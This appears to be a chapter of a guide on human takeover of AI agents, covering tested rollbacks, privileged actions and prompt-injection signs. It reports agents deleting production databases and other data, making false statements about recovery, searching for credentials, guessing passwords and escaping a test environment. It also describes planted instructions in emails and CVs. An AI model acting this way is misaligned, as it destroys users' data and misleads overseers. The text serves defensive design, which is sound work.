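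PocketOS probably lost nothing permanently from the deleted database, although the evidence for this is the word of PocketOS and Railway. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. Both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), also reports that the customer has all its data back. Earlier coverage, such as Techzine's, had reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data.

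Abdelwahab explains that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the older API that the agent used carried out deletions immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

PocketOS had no tested rollback, even though its data was eventually recovered. Crane did not know whether a recoverable copy existed, and his company could not restore one without Railway's help. Finding someone who could confirm that recovery was possible took most of the two days.

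At Replit, a platform on which an agent builds and runs software for its users, the agent by contrast wrongly said that a deletion could not be undone. In July 2025 it deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Lemkin, as quoted by LatestLY, said the agent assured him that the built-in rollback did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed all versions. He ran the rollback anyway, and it worked.

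The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation said a rollback included "any database changes". But the same passage described this as a feature of the development environment, so a reader could still have been unsure whether it covered a production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases and better rollback, according to SFist (2025).

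If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up data that he could recover. The opposite error is more dangerous before a write, because someone could allow a deletion after an agent wrongly says that a backup exists. In both cases, the agent's statement doesn't show whether the rollback works.

In autumn 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he came back from lunch to a message that the agent had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes and had not restored them. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, which kept copies outside the folder the agent was working in.

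The Swedish edition of the television programme *The Challenge* had no usable backup copy of its finished season. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports a newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an AI agent deleted the edit in October. The broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system, so AI may not have been involved. The producers have to re-edit the season from the raw footage.

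### What counts as a tested rollback

Each of these failures suggests something to check before an agent may make a change unattended. For the spare-parts company's nightly backup, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Restore the backup to a separate system. She loads it into an empty database on another server, because restoring over the live database would destroy the day's work if the backup turned out to be faulty.
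2. Check that it is complete. She compares the number of rows in every table with counts taken when the backup ran, adds up the invoices, and opens a sample of customers to see whether their orders are there.
3. Rehearse the reversal. On the restored copy she makes the proposed change, enters a new order as a customer would, and then undoes the change. The order has to survive.
4. Time the whole process, from the decision to restore until staff can work again. This includes looking for passwords and waiting for a supplier to answer.
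5. Try to destroy a spare copy of the backup with the agent's credentials, and with any others the agent could find on its server. Every attempt should fail, whether through the website, the command line or the programming interface.
6. Repeat the test after the system changes, for example after a new table, a new version of the database or a new login for the agent.

The completeness check has to look at contents. In October 2026 a Windows user reported on GitHub that a helper agent started by Claude Code had deleted 116 GB of personal files and projects while trying to clear temporary files. According to CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026), Claude Code then checked that the main folders existed and concluded that there was no damage, although the folders were empty. This is one user's account, but a person could make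 the same mistake with a restored database by checking only that every table exists when half of them have no rows.

The test measures the recovery time, which is how long the system is out of use, and the recovery point, which is the moment to which the data is restored. The recovery point determines how much work is lost. If the backup runs at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the customers at 4 p.m., the company loses 14 hours of orders. If the restoration takes three hours, staff can work again at 7 p.m. More frequent backups make the recovery point more recent but do not by themselves shorten the recovery time.

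A company has to decide how much of each it can accept and compare that with the measured figures. Grigorev got his data back in about a day with help from Amazon's support staff, a delay that may be tolerable for a website but not for a hospital. He has since set up a periodic test that restores the database.

### When a takeover is worth its cost

A takeover costs time, so it should prevent more loss than it causes. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed write is wrong and *q* the chance that rollback works. Let *R* be the cost of a successful rollback and *L* the loss if rollback fails. If the agent makes a wrong write, the average loss is:

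*q* × *R* + (1 − *q*) × *L*

Since the write is wrong only with probability *p*, letting the agent proceed costs *p* times this amount on average. Now suppose a person takes over at cost *C* and catches a share *d* of wrong writes. The company pays *C* for certain and still suffers the errors that the person misses, which are a share 1 − *d*. The takeover therefore saves *p* × *d* times the average loss, and it pays when:

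*C* < *p* × *d* × [*q* × *R* + (1 − *q*) × *L*]

Suppose one write in a hundred is wrong, a rollback costs $500, a failed rollback costs $500,000, the person catches 80% of errors, and a takeover costs $100.

| Chance that rollback works | Average loss from a wrong write | Loss that a takeover prevents, on average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $5,495 | $44 | The write may run |
| 97.6% | About $12,500 | $100 | Break-even |
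| 50% | $250,250 | $2,002 | Takeover |

Even if rollback has a 99% chance of working, the rare failures account for over nine-tenths of the average loss. The decision therefore depends on whether that chance, *q*, is above or below 97.6%, which the company does not know without a test.

Testing does not measure *q* precisely either. If each restoration were an independent trial, the company would need about 124 successes in a row to be 95% confident that *q* is above 97.6%, and no small company will run that many tests. A single full test is still very useful, because many causes of failure persist. A table missing from the backup, a lost password, or a copy stored in the wrong place will make every attempt fail until somebody fixes it. One careful test can reveal these problems, and its result holds until something changes.

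The calculation assumes that *q* is the same whether or not the write is wrong. That assumption failed badly in the PocketOS case, where the mistaken command also removed the backups needed to repair it. The calculation should use the chance that rollback works after this particular mistake, including the chance that someone notices in time. A soft deletion with a 48-hour delay doesn't help if the error only comes to light when a customer reports it a week later.

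The formula also assumes that the person adds no errors and that *C* includes the cost of delaying other work. The 80% catch rate is an assumption too, but in the example, with *q* at 50%, the takeover would be worth its cost even if the person caught only one error in 25. The formula compares average costs, so a company that would go bankrupt from a $500,000 loss should have a person take over sooner than the formula suggests.

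The formula must also apply to the whole job. Suppose the agent splits its 1,900 deletions into 100 batches, each with a possible loss of $5,000. With *q* at 50%, a takeover would prevent an average loss of only $22 per batch, so every batch could run without one. Together, the batches would carry about the same risk as the single command. Splitting helps only if someone checks the results between batches and can stop the rest.

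The formula is more lenient than the takeover rule when the possible loss is small. With the same *p*, *d* and *C*, a takeover is not worth what it costs if the worst possible loss is below $12,500, even when rollback is certain to fail. A company could write exceptions for such changes if it has good grounds for its estimate of the worst loss. PocketOS's agent wrongly guessed that it was deleting something in the staging environment, where the loss would have been small.

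This comparison is between a takeover and letting the write run. Approval would be less work than a takeover and might catch as many errors, but it only lets a person accept or refuse the command as it stands. Taking over also lets them raise *q* by making and testing a backup before anything is deleted.

### Making more of the work reversible

One objection to the rule is that it would stop most useful work, because agents constantly make changes nobody has tested reversing. Waghmare and Sufi's results give this some support. Using recorded runs from two benchmarks, they counted how often a gate would have required a person's approval before an action whose effects could at best be compensated for. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the average was about 1.57 requests per run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. All the runs came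 from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they assumed the person approved every request.

Saving a copy before each eligible file change removed just one of the 1,904 questions in the harmless runs, because only additions to private files were eligible. Adding backups to existing tools may therefore not be enough, and companies may have to redesign them.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built tools that can reverse their own changes. Their system coordinates several agents working at once, and it sometimes has to undo one agent's write so that another can go first. Each tool saves whatever a reversal will need, then makes the change, and has a script that restores the earlier state. The save has to come first because a command that deletes a database also deletes the information needed to rebuild it. Lyu and colleagues mark emails and payments as unrecoverable, and their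 system holds these back until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

Writing such tools by hand would take a long time, so a second agent, which may read the system but not change it, writes them. Over 71 tasks on a test cluster of servers, it built 25 tools. Twelve of these could make changes, and all 12 had a working reversal script. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks and took 80% as long as agents with an unrestricted command line, which completed 45. The result shows that requiring reversal did not prevent the work in this setting. It is not evidence that reversibility makes agents better, because Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the tools guiding the agent towards likely faults. The scripts also cannot repair a mistake found after a session ends, because the system then clears the saved information they need.

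The spare-parts company could ask for the same three parts with each proposal. For the orders of customers 1184 and 2207, the agent might submit this:

```
-- Save what the change will overwrite
CREATE TABLE undo_2207 AS
  SELECT order_id, customer_id FROM orders
  WHERE customer_id = 2207;

-- Make the change
UPDATE orders SET customer_id = 1184
  WHERE customer_id = 2207;

-- Reverse it, but only for orders still assigned to 1184
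UPDATE orders SET customer_id = undo_2207.customer_id
  FROM undo_2207
  WHERE orders.order_id = undo_2207.order_id
    AND orders.customer_id = 1184;
```

The last line skips any order that somebody has since moved elsewhere. Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar condition in a small database, and it preserved later changes in every trial. The gate should store the saved rows where the agent cannot delete them, and test the reversal script on a copy of the database before allowing the change.

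The company can also change the task. The agent could mark the 1,900 customers as duplicates and hide them from staff instead of deleting them, and the developer could reverse this by removing the mark. After a month without complaints, a person would delete them for good. Railway's staged changes are similar. Users and Railway's own agent can prepare a batch of changes, but nothing takes effect until someone reviews and deploys the batch.

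These designs are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo effects outside the agent.

The objection holds for some work. If an agent answers customers by email, the company has no way to undo a reply once it is sent. It can let the agent write drafts for a person to send, or it can document that it accepts the risk for routine replies.

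## Requests for privileged actions

A person may need to take over when an agent would have to use special authority to make a change, even if the company can reverse that change exactly.

### What counts as privileged

At the spare-parts company, six kinds of action count as privileged, because they use or change authority that ordinary users do not have:

| Kind of action | Example | What an error could lead to |
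|---|---|---|
| Granting permissions | The agent gives its own login full rights over invoices | Any later command can change invoices |
| Creating or reading credentials | It reads the administrator's password from a settings file | Any program with the password can act as the administrator |
| Changing security settings | It opens the database to connections from outside the company | Strangers can try to log in |
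| Deleting logs | It clears the server's command history to free disk space | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did |
| Deploying to production | It installs a new version of the web shop | Faulty code runs with the shop's full rights |
| Moving money | It refunds a customer who seems to have paid twice | The company may not get the money back |

Moving money, such as issuing a refund, gives the agent no new rights, unlike the other actions on the list. It is included because companies usually let only named employees spend their money.

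Whether an action is privileged depends on what it does, not on whether the agent's credentials allow it. Credentials may allow more than their owner intended, as at PocketOS, so the gate needs its own list of privileged actions.

An approval gate also cannot stop an agent that gains access without requesting it. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a test in which OpenAI's models left their testing environment, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. The models then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The Directorate repeated its advice to limit agents' permissions to the minimum, isolate them, and require human approval for high-impact actions. Only the first two measures could limit an agent that never requests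 approval.

### A permission granted for ten minutes

Suppose the developer gives the maintenance agent administrator rights over the database at 14:00 and revokes them at 14:10. She has tested the revocation, and afterwards the agent's login has exactly the rights it had before. Judged only by its rollback, this change is safe. But the agent could have done the following in the meantime, without any attacker being involved:

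| Time | What the agent does | What remains after 14:10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Creates a second administrator login for testing | The second login still works |
| 14:04 | Copies the invoices to a file on the server | The file is still there |
| 14:06 | Clears the database log because the disk is nearly full | The entries are gone |
| 14:08 | Schedules a nightly job that deletes inactive customers | The job runs that night |

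Revoking the permission does not reverse any of this. A permission is only as reversible as the least reversible action it allows, so a rollback test would have to cover everything the agent could do with it, which is practically impossible for administrator rights. Ten minutes is also a long time for software, given that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Privileged actions can also disable the takeover rule. With administrator rights, the agent could delete the saved rows that its reversal script needs, or change the gate's settings if they are stored in the same database. If it clears the log, the person who takes over cannot find out what happened. The gate therefore has to check for privilege separately, before it checks whether a change is reversible.

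A time limit is still useful if the permission is narrow. If the agent could only change the customer number on three named invoices, and the log was on a machine it could not reach, the developer could reverse everything the permission allowed.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that a less trusted party uses to exceed its own rights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners apply the term to a hypothetical procurement agent. An attacker inherits the agent's privileges through a minor tool. The organisation reviews those privileges only at deployment, and other agents come to rely on the agent's output. When the attacker sends carefully worded requests, the payment system checks that the agent may approve payments but doesn't check whether whoever is behind the request may do so.

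The attacker can also be an employee. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an update agent has broad write access to install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need.

To prevent this, a system can require each action to pass three tests:

```
allowed = the agent may do it
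          AND the person asking may do it
          AND the task requires it
```

The request to clean up the logs fails the second test because the employee has no right to delete them, and the third because installing a patch does not require deleting logs.

The service that receives a request can apply the second test only if it knows who is asking. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes how an agent can exchange an access token for a narrower one that works for a particular service and identifies both the user and the agent. AWS also lets an agent retrieve a user's stored credentials only when it is acting for that user.

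These measures fail when the user is authorized to take an action but does not want it. If a planted instruction steers an agent working for the developer, the token correctly identifies the developer, who has permission to do almost anything. Checking whether the task requires the action could still catch it, but only if someone has defined the task narrowly enough.

### Four safeguards, applied to three invoices

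Suppose customers 310 and 311 really are the same person, and three invoices have to move from 311 to 310. The company can limit the agent's authority in four steps.

The first is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task needs. The maintenance agent's login can read every table, but the agent needs only names, addresses and orders to find duplicates. The developer removes its access to the other data and to the settings file that contains the administrator's password. Much agent work may need few write permissions. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) reports that reads made up 96.9% of the tool calls by an agent that diagnoses faults at Kiro, Amazon's coding product. That agent mainly investigates, so the share would probably be lower for one that cleans up a database.

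The second step is to issue a credential for this job alone. Once somebody has approved the move, the system creates a login that can change the customer number on the three invoices. It withdraws the login when the job ends, so anyone who later finds it in an old file cannot use it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend such just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions.

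Separation of duties divides a job so that no single participant can complete it alone. The joint guidance suggests roles such as orchestrator, reader and actuator. Here, the reader would search the support mailbox but could not change anything. The orchestrator would turn the reader's findings into a list of proposed changes, and the actuator would carry out the approved ones without reading the mailbox. A planted email could still put a false entry on the list, but it could not reach the actuator, which holds the login. The division fails if all three share one set of credentials. The guidance also recommends running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

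Finally, a second person approves the move. The sales manager asked for the duplicates to be removed, so the developer can be the second person. If the developer had set the task herself, nobody else at the company would understand the command. The sales manager could confirm that the two customer records belong to the same person, but an outside database specialist would have to check the rest. An agent can never count as one of the two people, because it acts on behalf of whoever gave it the task.

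The joint guidance lets several agents together approve moderate-stakes actions, but high-stakes actions also require a person's approval. Agreement among agents is weak evidence if they run on the same model, since they may make the same mistake.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules for the final decision on which actions need approval, because a language model that reads the same hostile text as the agent might be manipulated into classifying a dangerous request as low-risk. The reviewer should see the data behind the proposal and its likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, the system should pass the request to someone else or use a safe default, usually blocking the action.

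### Standing approvals

Asking a person to approve every action is slow, so many systems offer standing approvals. The reviewer approves a pattern once, and later actions that match it run without further approval. As AWS points out, this means the reviewer exercises judgement when granting the approval rather than at each action.

Suppose the agent asks to give a reporting program read access to a temporary table. The developer agrees and ticks a box to allow all future commands that grant permissions. The next such command could give the agent full rights over the invoices, and it would run without further approval even though the developer had considered only the temporary table.

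AWS advises against ever issuing such unlimited approvals because they effectively remove human oversight from an entire class of operations. It recommends that approvals be narrow, recorded and revocable. Higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for them or require fresh confirmation at set intervals. Making privileged actions ineligible is safer, since one wrong grant can lead to many others.

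AWS has since introduced Greenlight, a service that also moves human judgement to an earlier point. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that AWS released it as a preview in December 2026 for companies that find constant human approval too slow. Customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to verify that the agents cannot break them. It starts with basic rules, including ones against privilege escalation, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. KBY Technologies cautions that a reliably enforced rule can still be wrong. If a company's rule allowed its agent to grant permissions whenever a task needed them, the service would enforce that mistake.

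### The AWS outage of December 2025

In December 2025, AWS had an outage in Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing company insiders, linked it to Kiro, an AWS AI coding tool. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their users and gave them the same permissions. Changes like these normally needed a second person's approval, but these engineers did not need it.

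Amazon disputes the explanation and attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It describes the event as extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

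A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon did not say in either statement whether the engineer had kept that default, or whether Kiro had deleted the environment. Even if Kiro asked and the engineer consented, one person would have approved the action instead of two.

Later reporting does not settle the dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, originally named changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a trend of incidents. The reference was removed before the meeting the document was prepared for. But the document covered a wider group of incidents, and Amazon says only one of them involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

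*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, states as fact that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off. The public evidence does not support that much certainty. The study's broader finding, that people's ability to stop an agent or undo its actions depends on how somebody has set it up, fits both accounts. An overly broad role is a fault in access control, and an agent that takes drastic action is likely to turn that fault into an outage. In either case, a gate that treated changes to production as privileged would have required a person's approval.

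Amazon has since required peer review for production access, but The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

A year after the outage, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which addresses the shared permissions. In *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026), Neha Rungta of AWS says that an agent "should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the product gives every agent, and every helper agent it starts, a verifiable identity and its own credentials. According to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, this replaces setups where an agent works with a human employee's permissions.

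An agent with a separate identity can have fewer rights than its user, but this is not automatic. KBY Technologies quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". Under that principle, the agent in the December outage could still have done everything the engineer's role allowed.

### Passwords in browser agents

A similar problem arises in consumer products when a browser agent reaches a login page. A password typed into the chat becomes part of the text the model reads, and planted instructions could then lead the agent to disclose it. OpenAI therefore advises users of ChatGPT agent not to type passwords into messages. The agent pauses at a login, asks the user to take control of its browser, and captures no screenshots until the user hands control back.

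In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a different login procedure for ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. Shortly before, OpenAI's documentation had said that this browser would not accept credentials. According to Notebookcheck, the agent now stops at a login page and shows a form where the user enters the username, password and any security code. OpenAI says these go directly to the remote browser. Before the form appears, a separate model checks where the data would go and whether the page looks like a phishing page, an imitation built to steal passwords.

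The procedure depends on an interface that lets the user take over, and this did not always work in practice. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the form worked on an iPhone with a simple login. On other attempts, the browser asked the reviewer to take over, but the interface froze or the login panel never appeared.

Google's browser agent can sign in to sites without the user typing anything. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that, with the user's permission, the browser's password manager can sign in without sharing the passwords with the AI model, and that the user can review the permitted sites and remove any of them. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports that Google extended this feature to its Gemini Spark agent so that users would not have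 to take over at every step.

Each permission on Google's list is a standing approval for one site, but it does not specify what the agent may do there. Hiding a password from an agent prevents the agent from revealing it or using it elsewhere, but once logged in, the agent can still do much of what the user can. In that respect, typing a password for an agent is the opposite of taking over from it, because the agent resumes work with more authority than before.

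Products therefore need further checks after the login. 9to5Google reports that Chrome's agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks. Before a purchase or a message, the agent only "will try to pause", which is a weaker safeguard than a required check. OpenAI's Atlas browser pauses on financial sites to make sure the user is watching. OpenAI says Atlas also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent enters none of the user's accounts without specific approval. That mode is enough for a task such as comparing prices, which needs no login.

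### When approval is enough

Google divides the work between agent and user by type of action. Its agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account, but is meant to ask only for confirmation before sending a message or submitting a form. A company can decide more precisely when a person must take over by considering what authority the agent would have after the action.

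A person should perform any action that would give the agent new rights, show it a secret, or weaken a check or a record. Approving the agent's request is not enough, because such an action affects later actions that the approver has not seen. If the agent needs a narrow, temporary right to finish its work, a person should create that right.

Approval can be enough if the agent's rights stay the same and another program carries out exactly what the person approved. For example, the agent could submit a new version of the web shop for review, and once the developer approves it, a separate deployment program would install that version using credentials the agent cannot reach. A refund could work the same way, with the amount and recipient fixed before approval. Both changes still need a tested rollback or a documented exception. The takeover rule still holds because the agent only proposes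 the privileged action.

The maintenance agent's request for the administrator's password is different because the agent would use it to override the database's refusal. Rejecting that one command would not be enough, so the developer takes over the whole task. She may well find that the refusal correctly protected customers with invoices, and that she can hide their duplicate records without giving anyone new rights.

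## Signs of prompt injection, and why they end the agent's authority

The maintenance agent can also do harm with an action that needs no special authority. When it proposes to email the customer list to a stranger, it is using a mailbox the developer gave it for its work. The email is dangerous because the request came from a message in the inbox, not from the sales manager.

### Direct and indirect injection

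OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct attack, a user tries to override instructions that rank above their own, such as those from the company running the system. In an indirect attack, instructions that someone has placed in outside content lead the agent to go beyond what its user asked for.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of indirect prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter uses a language model to score each candidate's CV against the job requirements. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

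The takeover rule mainly addresses indirect attacks, because the attacker needs no access to the agent. Anyone who knows the company's support address can get text to the maintenance agent. A single text can also reach many agents. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page.

Indirect attacks also succeed more often in tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 results in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that a company using the model will suffer a breach.

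### Why instructions and data have no firm boundary

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection after the language of database commands. Suppose the spare-parts company's web shop inserts a customer's search text directly into a database command. A customer who types a fragment of SQL could then make the database delete a table. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value to search for, whatever it contains.

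A language model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The labels that separate the user's request from a stranger's email are just more tokens in that sequence. Developers can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions, or put tags around outside text. David C considers such measures useful because they make attacks harder, but they only lower the chance that the model follows planted text.

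He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He advises assuming that an attacker who can reach the model can use any of its tools, and limiting those tools with ordinary software. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

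According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In the summer of 2026, Simon Willison's weblog quoted Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Both statements could be true, because a company can defeat every attack it has tried and still be unable to guarantee that it will defeat the next one.

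### Signs in the content, the action and the sequence

Nobody can reliably tell from inside the model whose instructions it is following, so a company has to rely on signs that its software can observe. Each of them can also have an innocent cause:

| Where | Sign | At the spare-parts company | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text addressed to an AI | An email gives orders to "any automated assistant" | A customer has forwarded an article about AI |
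| Content | Hidden or encoded text | An email contains white text on a white background | Newsletters often hide a preview line |
| Action | Unrequested recipient | The agent writes to an address the sales manager never mentioned | A customer has a new address |
| Action | Sudden need for secrets | The agent looks for a password while comparing addresses | Its own login has expired |
| Action | Departure from the task | Instead of merging duplicates, the agent changes delivery addresses | It noticed an error and tried to help |
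| Sequence | Sensitive action soon after reading untrusted material | The agent opens a stranger's email and then exports a table | The task requires it to check mail before changing records |

A company can check the content of every tool result for signs of prompt injection with a detector, typically a small language model trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. Ordinary code can help find hidden text by comparing what a mail program would display with what the agent would receive, and by decoding common formats before the detector runs. A list of forbidden phrases is a poor substitute because, as David C notes, attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

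Detectors have a related weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that many successful planted texts were not obviously harmful and did not openly try to override the user. A detector could not flag such texts without also raising many more false alarms.

Signs in the action do not depend on the attacker's wording. The gate can compare a recipient's address with those in the user's request and the company's records. It can check a request for secrets against its list of privileged actions. Detecting a departure from the task takes more judgement, so it usually needs a second model, like the classifier in auto mode.

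However, agents also do these things when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic describes an agent that ran into a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. An early version of Claude Opus 5 guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service, according to the Anthropic system card. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on realistic office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. Even with a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation, the model had a rate of 4.3% for unauthorised transactions and 1.4% for unauthorised messages to outsiders. These tests were not built around planted text. A suspicious action is therefore a good reason to stop that action, but only weak evidence of an attack.

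Signs in the sequence are the easiest to detect, because the gate only has to record what the agent has read. The developer could classify the support mailbox as untrusted, and the gate would then apply different rules to every action the agent takes after reading it. David C recommends a simple version of this, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of anyone whose information it processes. A stranger who emails support isn't allowed to export the customer table, so an agent that has read the stranger's email isn't allowed to either.

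Microsoft has developed a more precise version called FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as using information flow control. Systems of this kind generally label each piece of data and carry the label over to anything the program derives from it. Fixed rules then determine what the data may influence, based on its label. This doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack, but someone has to label the sources correctly.

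A change made soon after the agent reads untrusted text is, on its own, weak evidence of an attack. The maintenance agent reads mail so that it can change records, so nearly all its changes come soon after it has read something untrusted. "Soon" is also hard to define, because a planted instruction can take effect many steps later. The gate should therefore treat the agent as exposed for as long as the text could still be in its context window.

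A series of failed tool calls is another possible sign of prompt injection. David C expects attackers to need several tries to get an attack right, so failed calls may reveal one early. To notice them, a company has to log enough to reconstruct what happened, potentially including everything the model received and produced. An expired token or a programming error would also make calls fail.

### Why most alarms are false

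Suppose the maintenance agent and others like it receive 100,000 tool results, 10 of which contain planted instructions. A detector catches 90% of the planted instructions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless results.

- Real alarms: 10 × 90% = 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.4% ≈ 400
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 409 ≈ 2%

The detector wrongly flags only one harmless result in 250, yet about 98% of its alarms are false. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When real cases are rare, even a low error rate on the many harmless cases can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

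All the figures in this example are assumptions. Auto mode's published false-alarm rate is also 0.4%, but it applies to the classifier that blocks actions, not to the probe that scans content. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. For half the alarms to be real, about 440 of the 100,000 results would have to contain planted instructions, or the detector would have to flag only about one harmless result in 11,000. An inbox that anyone can write to might reach 440 during an attack, but a database that only employees can edit probably would not.

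A second sign can make an alarm much more informative. Suppose the agent would obey all 10 planted instructions, and a separate check on its actions flags 80% of the resulting actions and 1% of the actions that follow a false alarm. The check would then flag an action after about 7 of the 9 real alarms and 4 of the 400 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of the cases with both signs would be real attacks.

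This calculation assumes that the two checks make their errors independently, which they may not. For example, a supplier's harmless email telling all its customers' ordering systems about a new address could trigger both a content alarm and a message to an unexpected recipient. Requiring both signs also misses about 3 of the 10 attacks, so a company can't ignore cases with only one.

### A graded response

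The gate's first check, as written earlier, called for a takeover whenever an injection indicator was present or the gate could not rule one out. If every content alarm counted as an indicator, this would be too strict. At $100 per takeover, the figure used earlier, 409 alarms would cost $40,900 and stop at most nine attacks. A better version has an intermediate outcome:

```
decide(action):
    if content_sign and action_sign(action):    return TAKEOVER
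    if privileged(action) != NO:                return TAKEOVER
    if is_write(action) != NO
       and tested_rollback(action) != YES:      return TAKEOVER

    if content_sign and is_write(action) != NO: return SUSPEND
    if action_sign(action) and read_untrusted:  return SUSPEND

    # then BLOCK, ASK_PERSON or RUN, as before
```

SUSPEND means the gate holds this action and all later writes until a person has looked at the alarm. The agent can still read the company's own records, so a false alarm causes only a delay. Requests to outside servers should count as writes here, because they can carry data out of the company. If the detector crashes or returns no result, the gate treats the text as flagged.

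The person who responds first triages the alarm, quickly checking how serious it is. The developer would open the flagged email outside the agent's conversation, see who sent it, and compare what the agent was proposing before and after reading it. If the email is only a newsletter about AI, she clears the alarm and the writes continue. If it contains planted instructions, or she cannot tell whether it does, she takes over, even if the agent has not yet acted on it. At three minutes each, checking 409 alarms would take about 20 hours, much less than 409 takeovers would take.

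The email that asked for the customer list would skip triage. The gate would require a person to take over immediately, because the email addresses an automated assistant and the agent's next proposed action has an outside recipient nobody requested.

Under this system, anyone could halt the agent's work by sending suspicious emails. But if one agent reads the mailbox and another makes the changes, as in the separation of duties described earlier, the gate would only have to suspend changes based on the flagged email.

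### How often attacks succeed

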